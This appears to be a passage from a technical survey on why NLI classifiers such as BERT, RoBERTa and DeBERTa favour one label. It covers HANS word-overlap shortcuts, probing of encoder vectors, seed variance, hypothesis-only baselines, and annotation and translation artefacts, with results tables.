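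Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, measured how removing a suspected shortcut feature, such as high overlap, from MNLI pairs changed the probability a classifier gave to a particular label. One language model rewrote the pairs to remove the feature, and a second checked that the relation between the texts was unchanged. Removing any of three overlap features made both BERT and RoBERTa less confident in entailment. In a manual check of 100 rewritten pairs, 94 had kept their original label. A rewrite can change more than the target feature, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is better evidence of a shortcut than a correlation between overlap and errors.

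### HANS scores of newer encoders

Later encoders do better on HANS−, but they still prefer entailment. Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI five times each. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports three runs each for BERT, DeBERTa-v3-base and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative language model with a classification layer added. Alavi gives scores for HANS as a whole and for HANS−, and the HANS+ scores in the table are calculated from these.

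| Model | Source | MNLI | HANS+ | HANS− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Delbari and Pilehvar | 82.1% | 97.3% | 9.6% |
| BERT-base | Alavi | 84.6% | 98.0% | 20.0% |
| BERT-base | Delbari and Pilehvar | 84.3% | 97.7% | 32.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | Delbari and Pilehvar | 87.5% | 98.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Alavi | 87.7% | 99.0% | 36.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Alavi | 90.2% | 99.8% | 54.8% |

Accuracy on HANS+ is close to 100% for every model, and nearly all of the improvement is on HANS−. DeBERTa still labels 45% of the non-entailment items as entailment, although its error rate on MNLI is below 10%. On the worst of the three heuristics, it gets only 30% of the non-entailment items right. Qwen2.5-0.5B does about as well as RoBERTa on MNLI but considerably worse on HANS−, so a good MNLI score doesn't reliably show how strong the shortcut is.

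In signal detection terms, d′ rises from about 1.2 for BERT to about 3.0 for DeBERTa in Alavi's results, while c stays near −1.4. DeBERTa is much better at telling the two kinds of item apart, but it seems to lean towards entailment about as much as BERT does. The values of d′ and c are rough because the hit rates are so close to 100%.

The two BERT rows show how much the results for one model can vary. In the original HANS study, BERT averaged 12% on HANS−. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments it scored 52.4% on the whole of HANS, which implies about 5% on HANS− if its HANS+ score was near perfect, as in the other studies. All of these models were BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI. Even within one study, the random seed can change the results a great deal. Delbari and Pilehvar had one BERT run that scored 67.6% on HANS and another that scored 52.8%. They also cite earlier work in which accuracy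 on some parts of HANS ranged from 0% to 66% depending on the seed, while accuracy on ordinary validation data hardly changed. A ten-point gap on HANS− between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one architecture is less biased than another.

### Models that favour non-entailment on HANS

The preference can also reverse on HANS itself, with the word overlap unchanged. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested whether models would rely less on surface features if they also received a representation of each sentence's meaning. They used a parser to convert each sentence into an abstract meaning representation (AMR), a graph of concepts joined by labelled links that show, for example, who did what to whom. They wrote the graphs out as text and fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with the sentences alone, the graphs alone, or both, using ten random seeds for each version.

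| Input | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Share of HANS items labelled entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Sentences and graphs | 83% | 47% | 13% |
| Graphs only | 74% | 51% | 98% |

The paper is inconsistent about which label the models overused. One passage in the appendix gives around 98% as the graphs-only models' share of non-entailment predictions on HANS, but the main text and the table of predictions both give this figure for entailment. The sentence that gives 86.6% for the combined models is missing its verb, but the table shows that this is the share of non-entailment predictions, since the same models predicted entailment for 13%.

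All three versions have a HANS accuracy close to 50%, so their overall scores barely show that one of them has the opposite preference. The accuracy on each half follows from the last two columns. The sentence-only models got about 98% of HANS+ and 6% of HANS− right, and the combined models about 10% and 84%. The combined models were no better at distinguishing the two halves, since they answered "entailment" slightly more often when it was wrong (16%) than when it was right (10%). They even rejected some very simple inferences, such as from "Clearly the bankers waited" to "The bankers waited".

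Min and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they found that the preference depends on the form of the input. The combined models labelled 13% of HANS items as entailment when given both sentences and graphs, 25% when given only sentences, and 85% when given only graphs. The models' weights and the sentence pairs were the same each time. The graphs-only result needs some caution, because the models' MNLI accuracy in that condition was 36%, barely above chance.

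The researchers also gave AMR graphs to GPT-4o, which they prompted rather than fine-tuned. Adding graphs to the sentences made it answer "no" more often on both datasets. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. On HANS, predicting non-entailment more often can look like better reasoning because it corrects the errors that the test set was designed to expose. A higher HANS score is therefore convincing evidence of better reasoning only if accuracy does not fall on HANS+ and on ordinary data.

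A test with other kinds of sentences can make neutral look like the favoured label. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) describes 188 pairs based on the idea that an unusual wording suggests an unusual event. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he did something other than brake normally, whereas "Larry stopped the car" does not. DeBERTa-v3-large answered "neutral" on all 188 pairs, BART-large on about 98% and RoBERTa-large on about 89%. Every gold label was entailment or contradiction, so the accuracies were between 0% and 2.7%. These results may reflect the gold labels more than the models, because the wording only hints at how Larry stopped the car, and neutral is a reasonable answer under a strict reading of the task.

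## Does the preference come from pretraining, fine-tuning data or the classification layer?

A fine-tuned NLI model's preference for entailment at full word overlap could come from pretraining, from the labelled pairs in the fine-tuning data, or from the classification layer, which turns the encoder's vector into a label. The evidence suggests that it comes mainly from the labelled pairs. The classification layer doesn't use some of the useful information in the encoder's vector, but its weights come from training on those same pairs. The random seed also has a large effect on how strong the preference becomes.

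### Overlap in the MNLI training data

McCoy and colleagues counted how often each of the three HANS heuristics gives the right label in the MNLI training data. The heuristics are nested, so each row of the table includes the cases in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
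| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A model that always answers "entailment" would be right on 89% of the MNLI pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. BERT is right on only 84% of all MNLI pairs, so learning about word order would reduce the training loss very little.

In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these without giving up the first shortcut by adding a second, which is to answer "contradiction" when a negation disappears. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 pairs that neither shortcut gets right.

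The count depends on the method. Rajaee and colleagues found 782 non-entailment pairs with full overlap in a 66,000-pair subset of the same training data, three times as many as McCoy and colleagues counted in the full set. But even four times 782 would be less than 1% of MNLI.

Counts like these show that the shortcut fits the training data, but not that the data cause models to learn it. To test this, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, none of which appear in HANS itself, to the training set and retrained the models. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall (84.4%, against 84.1% before).

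BERT may have memorised the templates, so the researchers also tried leaving some out. In one run, the added data had passive premises with non-entailed hypotheses but none with entailed ones. This reversed the label BERT favoured for passives. Its accuracy on entailed passives was 0%, although BERT trained on MNLI alone gets nearly all of them right.

BERT may fail on HANS because it lacks the necessary grammar or because it doesn't apply grammar it already has. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) calls the first explanation representational inadequacy and the second a missed connection. If BERT already represents who did what to whom, a few training examples of one construction should teach it to use that information for NLI, and it should improve on other constructions too. If the grammar is missing, BERT should need examples of each construction.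 Adding a small number of MNLI pairs with altered syntax improved its performance on the construction in those pairs and on some others, but not on all of them, so BERT may lack some of the grammar.

McCoy and colleagues had leaned toward the same explanation. They cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. But their own BERT model scored 0% on subject–object swaps.

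### BERT before fine-tuning

The three older models in the HANS study (DA, ESIM and SPINN) were trained on MNLI without BERT's pretraining, and most of their scores on HANS− were lower than BERT's. So a model can acquire the preference without that kind of pretraining, although pretraining could still add to it.

To test this, Rajaee and colleagues turned NLI into the task BERT was pretrained on, filling in a missing word. They wrote the premise, a question mark, a blank and then the hypothesis, and compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the blank. This format needs no new classification layer, so BERT can answer without any NLI training. They then fine-tuned BERT on small samples of labelled pairs. For the last two columns of the table, they balanced the samples by drawing equally from four bands of word overlap for each label.

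| Examples per label | MNLI | HANS+ | HANS− | HANS+, balanced sample | HANS−, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% | – | – |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% | 95.6% | 9.3% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% | 82.2% | 21.5% |
| 64 | 49.6% | 99.4% | 1.1% | 69.8% | 35.1% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 7.7% |
| 256 | 56.4% | 98.1% | 3.3% | 84.9% | 17.5% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% | 86.8% | 15.8% |

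Before fine-tuning, BERT was about equally accurate on the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS. After fine-tuning on 32 examples per label, it answered "entailment" for 97.5% of HANS, even though its MNLI accuracy had risen by only five points and it still could not do the task.

This is too fast for the counts in the previous table to fully explain. By those counts, pairs with full overlap make up about 0.6% of MNLI, so a random sample of 96 pairs would contain fewer than one on average. BERT must have learned from something more common. One candidate is the tendency for entailed hypotheses to share more words with their premises, even without full overlap. Another is a general bias towards predicting entailment, since an MNLI accuracy of 47% is low enough that BERT could be wrongly predicting entailment for many pairs there too.

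Balancing the sample helped in most cases, but erratically. Accuracy on HANS− fell from 35% with 64 examples per label to 8% with 128, and with 256 the standard deviation over three seeds was 21.5 points. With 16 examples, the balanced sample produced a stronger preference than the unbalanced one. Accuracy on HANS as a whole stayed between 51% and 53%, so balancing changed how often BERT predicted "entailment" without making it better at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment.

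Rajaee and colleagues took this design from *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, in which Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested four models before training and after training on 512 examples per label.

| Model | MNLI, before | MNLI, after | HANS, before | HANS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 43.5% | 63.2% | 55.9% | 50.1% |
| BERT-large | 45.3% | 70.9% | 55.4% | 50.0% |
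| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 74.4% | 58.1% | 49.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1% | 84.3% | 62.6% | 54.8% |

All four models got better at MNLI and worse at HANS. Their HANS accuracy fell most on the lexical overlap subset, where RoBERTa-large eventually got 100% of the entailed pairs right but less than 10% of the non-entailed pairs. Three other wordings of the prompt gave similar results. Extra passes over the same examples made little difference, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the number of training steps.

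Utama and colleagues interpret this as forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites knowledge from pretraining that had kept the model from relying on word overlap. That is plausible for RoBERTa-large, but the other three had much less of that knowledge to lose, since 55% to 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The results without fine-tuning also don't rule out a weak preference. BERT filled the blank with "yes" for about 52% of HANS, compared with the 33% expected from an even choice among three words. As with the fine-tuned models, HANS alone can't show whether overlap caused the "yes" answers or whether BERT would put "yes" in that blank about half the time regardless of overlap.

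### Untuned models that give everything one label

Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their untuned BERT labelled nearly all of MNLI neutral, and their untuned RoBERTa labelled nearly all of it contradiction. Prediction bias, their measure of the gap between the most and least used labels, was 0.95 for BERT and 1.02 for RoBERTa, near the maximum for roughly balanced data.

The two results don't conflict. Chen and colleagues used an ordinary classification layer, which has random weights before fine-tuning. If BERT's vectors at the classification token are fairly similar for all inputs, random weights will give nearly every input the same label. That label would be due to chance, so it wouldn't be evidence about pretraining. This would be easy to check by redrawing the weights a few times and seeing whether the favoured label changes.

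The measures also differ, because prediction bias uses all three labels while the HANS scores merge neutral and contradiction. A prompted BERT that never answered "maybe" would have a prediction bias of about 1 on MNLI but could still appear perfectly balanced on HANS. Also, neither of the skewed models in Chen and colleagues' study favoured entailment.

Their few-shot results show that checking a model on only one dataset can miss prediction bias. After BERT had trained on 0.1% of SNLI, or about 550 pairs, its prediction bias had fallen to 0.12 on SNLI but was still 0.93 on MNLI, where its accuracy was 38%.

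### What a new classifier can find in the encoder's vectors

Delbari and Pilehvar argue that the fault lies in the classification layer, which draws its decision boundaries in the wrong place even though the encoder learns what is needed for HANS.

They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then froze its weights. For each HANS pair, they collected the final vector at the classification token, which has 768 numbers in this version of BERT. Then they trained a new linear classifier on these vectors using the HANS labels. This kind of classifier is called a probe because researchers use it to test what information the vectors contain.

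The probe got 95.6% of HANS right. BERT's own classification layer got 65.0%, because it labelled 83% of the pairs as entailment. The contrast was larger for DistilBERT, whose own layer got less than 10% of HANS− right while a probe reached 91.1% on HANS as a whole. On a set of numerical reasoning problems from the Stress Test, BERT's own layer scored 42.6% and the probe 97.4%. Delbari and Pilehvar also plotted the vectors in three dimensions. Most HANS pairs lay in the same region as MNLI's entailment pairs, but the two HANS classes formed separate groups within it.

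Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap between the model's own classification layer and the probe comes from the layer's threshold. The layer's accuracies on the two halves of HANS imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5, which would give 78% accuracy at a neutral threshold. About 13 of the 31 points between the layer and the probe therefore come from a threshold that favours entailment. The other 18 come from the layer weighting the 768 numbers differently from the probe. Moving the threshold, a correction covered in a later section, could recover only the 13 points.

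The 95.6% may be slightly inflated, because the probe seems to have been scored at least partly on the same pairs it was fitted to. As a control, Delbari and Pilehvar shuffled the labels at random and fitted the probe again. It scored 56.2%, when it should have scored 50% on unseen pairs. The same control on MNLI scored 48%, where 33% would be expected. Scoring the probe on its own training data could account for a few points, but not for the gap between 65% and 96%.

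A bigger problem is that all 1,000 pairs from a HANS template have the same label, so a probe that can recognise the 30 sentence patterns will get every label right without any inference. It could use the word "if" for one template and word order for another. A fairer test would fit the probe on 25 of the templates and score it on the other five.

Delbari and Pilehvar's own counterexample fits this explanation. They fine-tuned BERT to detect duplicate questions and probed it on PAWS, a test set made by scrambling the words of real questions. The probe scored 61.4%, barely above the 57.2% it scored with shuffled labels. They cite this as evidence that high scores are not automatic, but PAWS also has no fixed set of templates that reveal the label, so a probe that relied on templates would do badly there too.

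Even a perfect probe would show only that the vectors contain the information, not that the model uses it. The probe was trained on HANS labels, which the model's own classification layer never had. Delbari and Pilehvar acknowledge that finding the right boundary requires labelled data from the new dataset, and that separability may be too simple a measure of what a model has learned.

A badly placed boundary is not really a separate explanation from the training data, because fine-tuning adjusts the boundary to reduce errors on MNLI. Delbari and Pilehvar note that this training does not penalize errors on pairs unlike those in MNLI. Results from Utama and colleagues also show that the preference can arise without the random starting weights of a new layer. RoBERTa-large scored 54.8% on HANS after prompt-based training with no new layer, and 52.6% with one.

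### Training on overlap-balanced data

Delbari and Pilehvar also tested the data explanation directly. They sorted the MNLI training pairs into 100 bands of word overlap and, in each band, kept the same number of pairs for each label. This removed 40% of the data, so the labels are unbalanced well beyond the few pairs with full overlap. They then fine-tuned BERT on the rest. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

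| Training data | MNLI | HANS+ | HANS− | HANS | Share of HANS labelled entailment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 392,000 pairs | 84.7% | 97.7% | 32.4% | 65.0% | 83% | 1.54 | −1.23 |
| Balanced, 235,000 pairs | 81.6% | 79.1% | 48.8% | 63.9% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.42 |

Balancing cut the share of entailment answers from 83% to 65%, and the criterion c moved about two thirds of the way to neutral. This is some of the best evidence that the training data cause BERT's preference for entailment on HANS. Delbari and Pilehvar take the lack of improvement in overall HANS accuracy as evidence that overlap in the training data is not the main cause of the bias, but overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a preference for one label.

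Balancing did not help BERT tell the two kinds of pair apart, and its sensitivity fell by half. Some of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, since Delbari and Pilehvar found in another experiment that HANS became less separable when BERT trained on less of MNLI.

Balancing also left part of the shortcut in place. After balancing, one third of the full-overlap pairs are entailments. If about half of the non-entailment pairs have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in McCoy and colleagues' count, entailment is still the right answer for about half of the pairs without one, which are the kind HANS tests.

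### The random seed

Delbari and Pilehvar also fitted probes to their two BERT runs with very different HANS scores (67.6% and 52.8%), and the probes scored almost the same (95.5% and 95.0%). They conclude that the encoder learns the same things every time and that the variation comes from the classification layer, which starts from random weights.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) provide a much larger set of models for checking this. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the fine-tuning seed. The models' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93% of the pairs on average. But the models differed greatly on the non-entailment half of HANS.

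| Non-entailment items | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject–object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence, all | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, all | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Chance affected how strong the preference was but not its direction. All 100 models got at least 93% of the entailment items right for each heuristic, and even the best model scored just over 50% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. The three researchers suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, so small random differences early in training determine which one a model learns.

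Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where these models diverge. They took the ten best and the ten worst on non-entailed lexical overlap and stitched pairs of them together, joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. If only the classification layers differed, the encoders would be interchangeable and a stitched model would be a copy of the model that supplied its upper layers, so it would lose no accuracy wherever the two were joined.

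Stitching together two good models or two bad ones barely lowered MNLI accuracy. Stitching a good model to a bad one also had little effect at the lower layers, but accuracy clearly dropped when the join was in the last quarter of the encoder. The two groups therefore differ in their final encoder layers too. Delbari and Pilehvar's probe results can still be right, but two encoders can arrange the HANS pairs differently and both leave them separable, so equal probe scores don't show that the encoders are the same.

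Experiments by Utama and colleagues also suggest that the preference comes from the upper layers. When they froze the lower 12 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers during fine-tuning, the model scored 54.3% on HANS, about the same as with no layers frozen, so changes in the upper half are enough to produce the preference. With 18 layers frozen, it scored 61.6% on HANS, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.3% to 76.5%.

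Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, averaged the weights of pairs of the same 100 models in varying proportions and measured each mixture's loss on MNLI. The loss stayed low across all proportions when both models did well on non-entailed lexical overlap or both did badly. It rose in the middle when one did well and the other badly, which suggests that the two lie in separate low-loss regions. The random starting weights of the classification layer can't explain this by themselves, because they also differed between models in the same group.

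Models in both valleys use shortcuts. According to Juneja and colleagues, those in the smaller valley treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one tend to rely on the constituent heuristic, which requires at least some grammar. Longer training may not move a model out of the wrong valley. As the researchers trained models on the duplicate-question task, those near the boundary between valleys sometimes crossed it, but those deep inside a valley moved further in.

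### Runs that collapse to one label

In the early years of BERT, some random seeds could also make a fine-tuning run collapse. Mosbach and colleagues found such failures in the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) but not in BERT-base.

Part of the cause was a detail of Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each training step. Adam normally includes a "bias correction" (unrelated to label bias) that makes the early steps smaller, but the original BERT recipe left it out. With the usual settings, the correction shrinks the tenth step to about 15% of its uncorrected size and still has an effect hundreds of steps later. Three passes through RTE take only about 470 steps, so without the correction the steps were too large for much of the run.

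Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. Over 25 seeds, BERT-large's average accuracy on RTE rose from 50.9% to 67.3%, and the standard deviation fell from 4.5 points to 2.7. Bui and Wang's 2026 results show that the problem has not gone away entirely. A user can easily spot a collapsed run from its accuracy on ordinary test data, but could not have identified which of the 100 BERT models relied most on word overlap from their MNLI scores.

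## How can the way a dataset was built make one label look favoured?

A lopsided confusion matrix can come from the items as well as from the model. Choosing, writing, labelling and, in some datasets, translating the items can each leave a dataset artefact, a regularity that lets a model guess labels without doing the inference. Mistakes in translation and labelling can also make correct answers count as wrong.

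### Uneven class proportions

Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, trained a classifier on SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs made by applying rules to image and video captions. It was a hypothesis-only model, meaning that it never saw the premises, either in training or in testing. Such a model can't do inference, so it can beat the commonest label only if the hypotheses give the labels away. These were its answers on the test set:

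| True label | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3 | 1,411 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Neutral | 3 | 2,790 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Contradiction | 2 | 718 | 0 | 0% |

The model labelled 4,919 of the 4,927 items neutral, although only 56.7% of all the items are neutral. It still got 2,793 right, exactly as many as it would have by labelling every item neutral.

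The model was a Naive Bayes classifier. For each label, it multiplies the label's share of the training data by the probability of each word of the hypothesis under that label, and it picks the label with the largest product. SICK's training data are 56.4% neutral, 28.9% entailment and 14.8% contradiction. The words together must therefore be about twice as probable under entailment as under neutral before the model predicts entailment, and almost four times as probable under contradiction before it predicts contradiction. In SICK they hardly ever are, so the model predicts neutral for nearly every item. The predicted share of neutral is much larger than the true share because the model always picks the most probable label, rather than picking labels in proportion to their probabilities. The skew shows that this model found almost nothing useful in the hypotheses, but we can learn very little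 about inference from it.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and saw the same behaviour on four, including SICK. On ADD-1, which tests the effect of adding or removing an adjective, always choosing the more common label gave 85% accuracy.

Weak clues also make one label look favoured, but less strongly. In FN+, a dataset made by swapping single words, 57% of the development items are not entailed, and many of those are ungrammatical because the new word doesn't fit ("That is the way the system creations"). The hypothesis-only model got 76% of the non-entailed items right but only 44% of the entailed ones. By these figures, it answered "not entailed" for about 67% of the items, ten points more than the actual share.

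When a model that reads both texts is unsure, the class proportions in its training data also affect which label it predicts. A model that fits SICK's proportions well in effect adds about 0.67 to the neutral score relative to entailment (the natural logarithm of 56.4/28.9, the ratio of their shares) and 1.34 relative to contradiction. This improves its accuracy on SICK, but on a balanced test set the same model would show a constant preference for neutral.

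### Clues in the wording of the hypothesis

SNLI and MNLI are nearly balanced, so class proportions can't explain a skew there. The wording of the hypotheses can. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that crowdworkers seem to have relied on a few quick strategies for each label:

- For entailment, they made the premise vaguer, turning "dog" into "animal", "guitar" into "instrument" and exact numbers into "some" or "at least".
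- For neutral, they added plausible details, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", or a reason for the action.
- For contradiction, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping.

The annotation guidelines may have encouraged some of this. In their example of two dogs in a field, the entailed sentence contains "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral one ends with a purpose clause, "to catch a stick".

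Hypothesis length also helps predict the label in SNLI. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Some crowdworkers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by just deleting words from the premise. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs but in only 0.2% of the others. MNLI has a similar pattern, from which models learn to use word overlap as a shortcut for predicting entailment.

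Together, these clues reveal a lot about the label. The table also includes results from *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which used a much stronger model.

| Source | Hypothesis-only model | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Always the commonest label | 34% | 35–37% |
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes | 63.3% | – |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText, which counts words and word pairs | 67.0% | 52–54% |
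| Poliak and colleagues | Recurrent network | 69.0% | 55–56% |
| Saxon and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 71.6% | 60–61% |

Counting words already gets most of the way, and a large pretrained model adds only a few points.

Language models leave even stronger clues than crowdworkers do. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three of them the SNLI instructions and about a third of its training premises. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 72% on the human hypotheses, 86% on those from Mistral, 91% on those from Llama 2 and 96% on those from GPT-4. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. (A score that high can also be a sign of faulty evaluation code.)

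A model can succeed without the premise by using knowledge about the world rather than an artefact of the dataset. On SPR, a set of statements about the participants in an event, the model of Poliak and colleagues correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Such items are still poor tests of inference, because a model can label them correctly without the premise.

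Clues like these don't have to skew how often a model predicts each label. On SNLI, Tsuchiya's model predicted entailment for 37% of the items, neutral for 31% and contradiction for 32%, all close to the true shares, because there are clues for every label. A skew appears when the test set has a different mix of clues from the training set. If a model has learned that negation means contradiction, a test set full of negated hypotheses will make contradiction look favoured.

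A particular model may not have learned to use the clues in the hypotheses. Tsuchiya tested two recurrent networks, trained on full SNLI pairs, with every word of the premises replaced by an "unknown" symbol. They still scored 54% and 49%, so they must have been using the hypotheses. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports the opposite result for newer models. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, trained on full MNLI pairs, scored 35% to 36% without the premise, no better than always choosing the most common label. The paper takes this as a sign that they don't exploit the clues. That conclusion is too generous, because a model could use the clues when there is a premise and still score about 35% on this test by giving the same label to every pair without one.

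### The word–label z-statistic

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test for individual words. They assume that no single word should carry information about the label. With three balanced labels, each label should then go with a third of a word's occurrences. If a word occurs n times, and a fraction p̂ of those occurrences have a certain label, the test statistic is

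z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is 1/3. It measures how many standard errors the observed fraction lies above the expected one.

*FarsTail* (Amirkhani, AzariJafari and colleagues, 2020) gives word counts for MNLI. "Any" occurs 7,739 times in the hypotheses, 5,430 of them in contradictions, so p̂ is 0.702. The standard error is √(0.222/7,739) = 0.00536, and z is (0.702 − 0.333)/0.00536, or about 69. "Nobody" has almost the same fraction, 612 of 881 or 0.695, but its z is only 23 because it is much rarer.

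Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI and corrected for the number of tests, which puts the cut-off at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 1,000 times passes the cut-off if 41% of its occurrences share a label, while a word that occurs 100,000 times needs only 34.1%. The test therefore picks up very common words that only slightly favour one label. "For" and "to" have the highest z values for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. The proportion itself, p̂, is a better measure of how strongly a word favours a label.

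Collecting more data in the same way won't remove a word's association with one label. Gardner and colleagues model an annotator who thinks of sentences without any bias but discards a fraction r of those where the word goes with the "wrong" label. With two labels, the annotator keeps 1 − r sentences with the wrong label for every one with the right label, so the right label's share is 1/(2 − r). This share doesn't depend on n, while z grows with the square root of n. If the model is extended to three labels, the share becomes 1/(3 − 2r), and the figure for "any" corresponds to discarding 79% of the sentences where it wasn't part of a contradiction. The model isn't meant to describe literally how crowdworkers write, but it explains why more artefacts reach statistical significance in a larger dataset built by the same procedure.

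The starting assumption is debatable, because an entailed sentence is often more general than its premise, so "animal" should probably appear more often in entailments even in a carefully built dataset. Gardner and colleagues accept that such correlations can be real facts about how people use words, but they argue that a model should not score higher on a test of language understanding because it has learned them.

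Gardner and colleagues also measured how much these words change a model's output. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a fine-tuned model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. With ALBERT trained on SNLI, a label's average probability was higher for its high-z words than for its low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. With RoBERTa trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth of the data, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues admit, and a real premise might outweigh the effect. Still, a shift of 10 points would change the model's answer in many cases where the top two labels are close in probability.

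### Translated and native test items

XNLI is a test set in the style of MNLI that professional translators translated from English into 14 other languages. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) ran XLM-R, a multilingual model related to RoBERTa, on the English items and their translations. Each label is correct for 33.3% of the items.

| Training data | Test items | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
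|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | English | 32.4% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| MNLI | Translated | 27.0% | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| MNLI, translated to Finnish and back | English | 34.3% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| MNLI, translated to Finnish and back | Translated | 33.1% | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The model trained on ordinary MNLI appears unbiased in English but biased against "entailment" in all the other languages. The retrained model in the last two rows also trained only on English text, yet its skew nearly disappeared, which is evidence against weaker command of the other languages as the explanation. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the skew to translators working on premises and hypotheses separately. A word that occurs in both English sentences may be translated as two different words, which lowers the overlap, and these models favour non-entailment when overlap is low. On this account, the retrained model was less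 skewed because its training data contained the same kind of mismatch.

*XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) compares translated items with native ones in Basque. The translated items come from XNLI and were translated by machine, then corrected by professionals. The native set is small and pairs sentences from Basque news with hypotheses written by Basque speakers. The table gives the best model's F1 score for each label.

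| Label | Translated items | Items written in Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 83.0 | 71.2 |
| Neutral | 80.7 | 73.9 |
| Contradiction | 87.7 | 80.3 |

The same model does worst on the neutral label in the translated items and on the entailment label in the native ones. Someone who used only one of these test sets would reach a conclusion about the model's weakest label that the other set contradicts.

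The change of order is uncertain, though. The native set has only 207 items per label, so each of its scores could easily be off by six points, and entailment and neutral are less than three points apart. The drop of almost 12 points for entailment is more reliable, but F1 doesn't show whether the model predicted that label too often or too rarely.

Translation may not be the cause either. Heredia and colleagues told the native writers to avoid known artefacts, and contradictions in the native set share about as many words with their premises as entailments do. That alone would lower the entailment accuracy of a model that relied on word overlap. The native items also mention Basque culture more often, which could make them harder.

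Translation can also make the gold labels wrong. In the uncorrected machine translation, "No, I live off campus" became a Basque sentence meaning "I don't live off campus". Heredia and colleagues found that translation errors most often turned entailments and contradictions into neutral pairs. These pairs kept their original labels, so a model that classified the Basque pairs correctly would seem to overuse the neutral label.

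### Disputed gold labels

The original English labels aren't fully reliable either. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI development items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

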